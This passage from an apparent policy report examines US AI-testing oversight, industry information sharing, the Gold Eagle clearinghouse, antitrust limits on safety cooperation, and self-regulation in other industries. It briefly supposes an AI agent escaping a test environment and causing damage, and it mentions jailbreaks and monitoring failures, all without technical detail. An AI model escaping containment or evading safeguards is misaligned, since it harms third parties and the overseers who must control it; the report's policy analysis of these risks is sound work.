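The US centre's findings are a useful safeguard only if politicians cannot easily change them. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November NIST's head was also running the centre as acting director. Burns's experience at Anthropic qualified him for the job but also tied him to one side of a political fight, which is a drawback of recruiting from companies.

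In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. They also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they finished in early August. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, so the agencies' work on the order had become a much less convincing reason for the pause.

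In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, so he had already accepted some White House involvement.

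Some people outside the White House also see advantages in the move, and told AP that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support them, because the centre had tested Fable and nobody with power paid much attention. Kratsios, one of the officials the three would report to, had also told Congress that the centre needed more resources.

Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Cairncross also has a conflict of interest, because his office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If testers who reported to him found such a model fairly harmless,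 they would be telling him his request had been unnecessary.

OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role, probably both because the centre has skilled staff and a long relationship with the company, and because a civilian body that can only give advice is easier for a developer to deal with than the NSA. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow the industry down, whoever ran the tests.

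A testing centre can be close to politicians and still do useful work. UK AISI is part of a government department, and in September 2025 it took its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Outsiders can still judge some of its work because it publishes research and companies report what it finds. The US centre's halt in publication is therefore more worrying than its new reporting lines. If it published its main findings after a fixed delay, with the dangerous details removed, readers could compare them with what the White House and the companies had claimed.

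Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, described a different problem to AP. The White House is encouraging companies to hire their own evaluators, as the Accord requires, and it is unclear what that leaves for government testers to do. They could run classified tests, which a private auditor can't easily do. They could also check the auditors' work, but nobody has given the centre that job.

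### What institutes share across borders

The US centre and UK AISI share research and work together on testing under a memorandum of understanding. This lets them divide the work and check each other's results, and gives the US centre some benefit from UK AISI's larger staff.

A wider network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the European Union. The members mainly share methods. In their first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the scores. Anyone could download that model, so they did not have to negotiate access. Small differences in how they set up the tests affected the results, which is important because a company could quote whichever institute gave it the best score.

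Sharing an unreleased model is much harder. A company that trusts one government with a version of its model without safeguards has not agreed to give it to nine others, and some members have little capacity to secure it. Most institutes must therefore rely on published reports, which is another reason the American halt matters outside the United States.

American export controls could also block model-sharing arrangements that already work. Taken literally, the June order on Fable and Mythos covered UK AISI's testers, who are mostly foreign nationals, even though they had already found several vulnerabilities in the two models. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished August framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American officials could lose help from the testers who have reported the most flaws in American models.

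## Company forums, information sharing and antitrust law

A government testing centre examines one company's models at a time, and confidentiality terms may prevent it from telling other developers what it found. Developers can also warn each other directly. If a trick for getting past one model's safeguards also works on five other companies' models, a single warning could alert all five before they are attacked. But these companies are competitors, and American antitrust law makes some agreements between competitors illegal even when the companies have good motives.

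### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit that its members fund and govern through a board of their representatives. *The AI Security Landscape*, the testimony the Forum's executive director gave to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six members. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord, are not members, and neither are the Chinese developers. A warning sent only to members would therefore not reach xAI, the signatory with the lowest safety grade.

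Much of the Frontier Model Forum's public work consists of short technical papers. In early 2025 the Forum published one on the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and another on how to report tests of biological risk. It also answered the White House's request for comments on the AI Action Plan.

The Forum had a mandate to share information about risks from the start, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025, 20 months after the launch. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for a year to define what they could share. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

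- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards).
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including information about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting without human direction.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have since shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. That is plausible, because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. But this is the Forum's own account, and outsiders can hardly check whether a company withheld its most embarrassing problems.

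Members also have commercial reasons to share information. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to share ways to detect Chinese distillation of their models, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Stopping distillation might keep dangerous abilities out of models with weaker safeguards, but it would also protect the three companies from cheaper competitors. Sharing detection methods is therefore harder to defend as pure safety work than sharing a warning about a jailbreak.

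### The US government's consortium

In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched a much broader forum, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, according to its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. Members included the leading AI developers, universities, civil society groups and companies that use AI. They were supposed to help NIST write guidelines on red-teaming, capability testing, risk management, security and labelling AI-generated content.

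NIST publishes guidelines under its own name, so it is hard to tell how much the members contributed to any of them. A group this large can be useful for agreeing on general methods, but a company would be unwise to tell 200 organisations about a flaw it had not yet fixed.

The consortium's purpose changed after the 2024 election. In March 2025 NIST sent members a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias", according to Knight (2025) in WIRED's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. The Forum's members set their own agenda, so they can keep it the same when administrations change, but they can also leave out subjects they dislike.

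### Gold Eagle

By 2026, AI models were finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people could fix them. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury to work with AI developers and companies that run essential services to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. One aim was to stop participants from duplicating each other's work, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

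Gold Eagle got its own software in August, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps the Treasury run the clearinghouse. A report now goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone uses AI to find a flaw and chooses to report it. Nobody has to.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and removes duplicates.
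3. If the report qualifies, it opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
4. Coordinators contact the maker of the software, and government and industry engineers help decide which flaws to fix first.
5. The clearinghouse helps distribute the fix to the people who need it.

Without Gold Eagle's coordination, if ten companies' AI agents found the same flaw in a free program, its volunteer developer might get ten reports and have to work out that they described one problem. People can report flaws anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* adds that the institute's legal status requires it to be independent and generally bars it from competing with private companies, which should make companies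 more willing to trust it with secrets.

Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The government did not name the participating AI companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle does not replace reporting an actual attack, which companies still do through other channels.

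### The law that protects companies that share

Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cybersecurity information with each other, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It also exempts the shared information from freedom of information requests, preserves companies' trade secrets, and lets federal agencies use the information only for cybersecurity. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Wiley, adds that the law protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing and from regulatory enforcement.

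The law fits some AI dangers much better than others. The Forum's agreement covers both a description of how an escaped agent broke into another company's network and a finding that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, but probably only the first would qualify as cybersecurity information under the law.

Congress has let the law lapse twice since September 2025 and renewed it only for short periods. As of early December 2026, it was due to expire on 11 December. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations support that extension. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing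 law through December* (2026) reports.

A senior White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. That may be too pessimistic, since the law's lapse in October 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But that lapse lasted only about six weeks, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to end it. They might behave differently if they thought the protection was permanently gone.

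### What Gold Eagle has done so far

A month after the launch, experts still could not tell how useful Gold Eagle would be, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought checking reports and removing duplicates would be valuable if done well, but she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects.

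Alex Stamos, an executive at a company that sells AI security, thought the government had no need to step in because industry was already doing the work well. His job gives him some interest in this view. The Linux Foundation, with supporters including Anthropic and Microsoft, had started a similar scheme called Akrites, and the security company Chainguard had started another called Athena. The government's advantage over these schemes is that it knows more about what foreign spies are trying to attack, so it can help companies decide what to patch first.

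Stamos also argued that the government should rebuild CISA, which already had this role, instead of giving the lead to the Treasury. CISA has lost over 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Moussouris also raised the issue of trust, saying that security researchers have worked with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for years, but not with the Treasury.

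In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter asking governments to coordinate communication with industry about AI-enabled attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

OpenAI's AI found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 69% of websites use, but details leaked in October before the planned announcement, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*. A flaw like this is hard to keep secret because many people have to know about it to fix it everywhere.

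On 28 October a CISA official said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Hackers breached a Treasury system, and on 1 December members of Congress questioned bank regulators about their own defences, as FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports. Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE, so the breach does not mean that Gold Eagle's reports leaked, but it may make companies less willing to submit them.

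### Why a company might hide an accident

A company can fairly easily tell the government about a flaw in somebody else's software, but reporting its own accident is harder. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which information usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, by a fixed deadline.

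Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and causes damage that nobody has traced to the company. Reporting the accident would cost the company $20 million, with $12 million from lawsuits and regulators and $8 million from lost customers. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 25% chance that someone finds out, and the scandal would cost $40 million. The expected cost of hiding the accident is therefore $10 million, half the cost of reporting it.

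If a report on how the agent escaped helped five other developers each avoid $5 million in damage, it would be worth $25 million to them. But the company that reports gets none of that benefit, so it has no financial reason to consider it.

In this example, protection from lawsuits and regulators would cut the cost of reporting to $8 million, less than the $10 million the company expects to lose by hiding, so it would report. Confidentiality alone would save the $8 million in lost customers, but the company would still expect to lose $12 million by reporting, so it would not report. With both kinds of protection, reporting would cost nothing.

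A legal duty to report makes hiding an accident more expensive. To work in this example, the fine would have to be more than $40 million, so that a 25% chance of paying it and suffering the scandal would cost more than $20 million. The $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 would add only $250,000 to the expected cost of hiding. Better detection would help much more. Even with no fine, the company would report if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

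Companies worry about this kind of exposure. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that tells Gold Eagle about its own flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury contains the agency that supervises national banks, so a bank has some reason to be careful even though the 2015 law limits what officials may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (May 2026) called for clearer protections for AI developers who share information. The Forum's members would benefit, but the request is reasonable.

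Some of the lawsuits in the example would come from people the agent had harmed, and the company would have less reason to prevent the next accident if too much protection meant it never had to pay them. A safer compromise would stop regulators and courts from using the report itself against the company but let victims prove their case with other evidence. Confidentiality also makes it harder for customers to avoid a careless company, because they don't hear about its accidents. Officials could reduce this problem by waiting a while and then publishing what went wrong, without the company's name.

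### Research that companies and governments pay for together

Companies also jointly fund outside safety research. In October 2023 the Forum's founders and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The committee advising on its grants included both independent experts and experts from AI companies, so the companies had some influence over who would study their products.

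UK AISI's Alignment Project gives the companies less control. UK AISI runs the selection of projects and takes advice from outside scientists, including Yoshua Bengio. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and UK AISI had chosen the first 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which it said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) paid for more projects without creating a new selection process.

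This arrangement is better for research that might embarrass a funder, because the funder cannot pick the winners. But the fund is still not completely independent, because UK AISI may be reluctant to choose a subject that all the companies dislike if it needs their money for the next round.

### What antitrust law allows

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety cooperation can fall into either group, depending on what the companies agree to do.

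| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share facts about a jailbreak or an attack | Low, unless they also discuss prices, customers or release dates | Share only technical facts, through a neutral body |
| Set a common safety standard | Moderate: they could write it to exclude a rival | Let outsiders take part, and let independent evaluators apply it |
| Agree to slow development or delay releases | High: it resembles an agreement to limit output | Let a law or a regulator set the limit |
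| Ask the government together for a safety law | Very low | Make no private agreement in the meantime |

Companies can use common standards to shut out competitors, as in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. An industry association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its safety code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which narrowly failed. The Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from an antitrust lawsuit, although they had argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard. An AI safety standard would raise the same suspicion if developers of closed models outvoted developers of open ones.

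Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement to compete less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless.

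Antitrust law gives companies much more freedom to lobby the government together than to make private agreements with each other. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this. AI companies can therefore lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, even though a private agreement to slow down might be illegal.

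### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with its proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

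The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) and that slower progress makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

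The July statement seems weak evidence, because the *Noerr* decision protects asking a government to act. The exchange on 12 September is more useful to the plaintiffs, since it involved the heads of the companies and concerned their own conduct. But the plaintiffs must show that the companies committed to slowing down together, and an executive can praise an idea in public without promising to carry it out. They must also show that slower development harmed subscribers, which is difficult when nobody knows which products the companies would otherwise have released.

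The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and companies have to pay lawyers in the meantime.

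### A waiver or clearer guidance?

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think companies had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work.

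Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Companies can already test their own models, publish the results and warn each other about attacks, so Altman is right about much of the work. Amodei's request matters more for talks about pace, where the legal risk is highest. OpenAI seems to want more protection than Altman's reply suggests, since it has lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that exchange information.

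A waiver from the executive branch would only partly solve the problem. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but that promise would not stop subscribers from suing or bind European competition authorities. Congress would have to pass a law to block private suits in the United States, as it did for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the next year Congress added the exemption that Gold Eagle now relies on.

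The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption wide enough to cover "safety" could protect companies that delayed a cheaper product and called the delay a precaution, while guidance lets regulators describe acceptable conduct without giving up the power to prosecute. Guidance is probably enough for sharing technical facts, but it would do much less for an agreement to slow down, because that is the kind of cooperation most likely to bring private lawsuits.

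The administration has shown little interest in helping with an agreement on pace. Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, with the lawsuit still pending, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people's abilities, than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

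The legal risk would depend heavily on the terms of the agreement. If the companies agreed that nobody would release a model above a certain level, they would be limiting the quality of what they sell, and a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output. If any company could pass the limit by meeting a published safety test, the agreement would look more like a common standard. OpenAI and Google should not vote on whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, because both would profit from rejecting them. Using an independent evaluator would reduce the legal risk, and a limit set by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem.

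OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A more capable model usually has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that models could not go below without approved safeguards.

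Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, and companies could compare their models by measuring it on the same text. An agreement between companies needs a measure like this so that each can check that the others are complying. Cartels also need a way to check compliance, so publishing the figures would make the agreement more reliable but would also make an antitrust lawyer more suspicious of it.

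Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The limit would treat two models with a perplexity of 4 as equally capable, even if one had also had months of this training and could break into computer networks.

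This is a serious objection to the measure, though not to the idea of agreed limits. It also matters legally, because companies would find it hard to justify restricting competition with a limit that a dangerous model could pass. Using several measures together, including tests of what a finished model can do, would be harder to game. But the companies would also have more to disagree about, which would give them more reason to let someone else set the limits.

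## Joint safety bodies in other industries, and plans for AI

Competitors in several older American industries, including nuclear power, airlines, stockbroking and chemicals, have let a joint body limit or inspect what they do. The results varied. Deaths on commercial flights fell steeply, while members of a chemical industry programme cut pollution no faster than other companies.

### Nuclear power: grades from other operators

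In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They recognised that one company's actions could affect all of them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

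About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, who know where problems are likely to be. INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade. The public doesn't see the grades, which probably makes workers more willing to admit mistakes, but the companies' chief executives see one another's grades at a yearly meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing and can cost money, because the industry's collective insurer considers it when setting premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

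If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can complain to the company's board. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed specific problems. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so severely that the company's chairman and president both left the next year. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, and senior executives responded by strengthening it.

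The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over its members, as Congress's audit office found in *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 1991), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

Fear that another accident would end the nuclear industry was probably a stronger motive for creating INPO than the law to which the blogger Jack Devanney traces it. That law makes all reactor owners help pay for a large accident at any one plant, but in 1979 each reactor's share was at most $5 million.

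Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the average American reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by 2002. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of this change, Rees treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

It is hard to know how much of the credit INPO deserves. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, each of which now costs roughly $10 million. Every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in studies of concentrated industries. Both INPO and the NRC missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio,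 where workers found a large hole in the reactor's lid in 2002.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes two new difficulties for INPO. First, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups that have never run a reactor and may see INPO as more red tape. Second, the NRC's chairman has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, cutting inspections could weaken both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* similarly objects to replacing government inspections with companies' self-assessments.

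### Airlines: shared data and a target

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team consists of US airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the late 1990s it set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%.

The team studied past accidents to find common causes, such as crews flying a working aircraft into a hillside. It then estimated how much each remedy, such as a better terrain alarm, would reduce the risk, and members agreed to adopt the most useful ones. Later, airlines pooled data from ordinary flights so that analysts could find problems before a crash.

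The FAA attributes some of the 83% to new aircraft and regulations. Still, the team set a target in advance and the industry met it, which is better evidence than most voluntary programmes have. The team can't fine anyone, but it seems not to have needed to, because a crash at one airline frightens every airline's passengers and the FAA can make a remedy compulsory if airlines ignore it.

Collecting data only helps if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come too close to each other there 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years.

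### Stockbrokers: a private body that can expel members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much more formal power. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join, and more than 3,000 have. Their fees pay for FINRA's inspectors. FINRA writes rules, which usually need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can fine, suspend or expel firms or individual brokers. Anyone it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

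Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the industry that funds it. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year. These figures don't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, but they suggest that the power to expel people has little effect if an organisation rarely uses it.

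FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his huge fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated warnings, so having a public regulator oversee a private one does not guarantee that either will notice a problem.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body on the same model would probably need a public agency to review its most severe penalties.

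### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

Responsible Care began in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association required its members to adopt six codes containing over 100 practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote their study, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

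King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They compared members with non-members in four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant, given its number of employees, its branch of the industry and the year.
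3. They calculated how far each plant was above or below that estimate.
4. They averaged these differences across each company's plants and measured the change from one year to the next.

Suppose plants of a certain kind usually emit 100 units, and one plant emits 130. The next year, that plant cuts its emissions to 120, but the usual level falls to 80. It is cleaner than before, but its excess has grown from 30 to 40 units, so King and Lenox would count it as falling behind.

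Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox gave each company its own baseline, a method that can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the study. They therefore have fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it down. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

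Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the study did not properly account for companies' choice to join. They also distrusted some of its data, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They too found no reduction in pollution from membership. In some versions of their analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% compared with similar non-members.

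The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Companies had more reason to help one another prevent explosions than to reduce routine emissions, because an explosion can damage the whole industry's reputation.

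Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry created its programme. This benefited members but could also have weakened their reason to police one another.

Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005, but this did not solve the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. These findings are discouraging for the Accord, which also relies on external auditors without specifying penalties.

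### How AI compares

The four cases suggest that a joint body works best when one member's accident hurts the others, someone can measure members' performance, poor performance has consequences, and a regulator can step in. Four cases are too few to prove that each condition is necessary, and the airlines' team worked without imposing penalties itself.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Airlines | Stockbrokers | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
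|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Yes for disasters, much less for routine pollution | Somewhat |
| Somebody can measure performance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since fraud can stay hidden | Yes, but the programme set no targets | Partly |
| The body can punish members | Through grades, boards and insurance | No | Yes | In theory, by expelling them | No such body exists |
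| A regulator can step in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a company breaks the law | Yes, but unpredictably |

A safety problem at one AI company can hurt others. Officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon after the Fable shutdown, possibly because of it. But AI companies can gain from a rival's trouble, as OpenAI did when it signed a contract for classified work during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, note that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. In 1979, most of them had their own local customers and could share a safety improvement without losing business to one another.

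**Measurement.** AI companies could count escapes from test environments, successful attacks on safeguards and monitoring failures, much as nuclear operators count unplanned shutdowns. Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure. Five careless developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, would together have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. If they were ten times safer, the chance would be 95%, so a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that they were careful.

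Counting smaller incidents would be more informative, but a company that looked harder for them would appear worse. Airlines reduced a similar problem by generally not punishing crews who reported their own honest mistakes.

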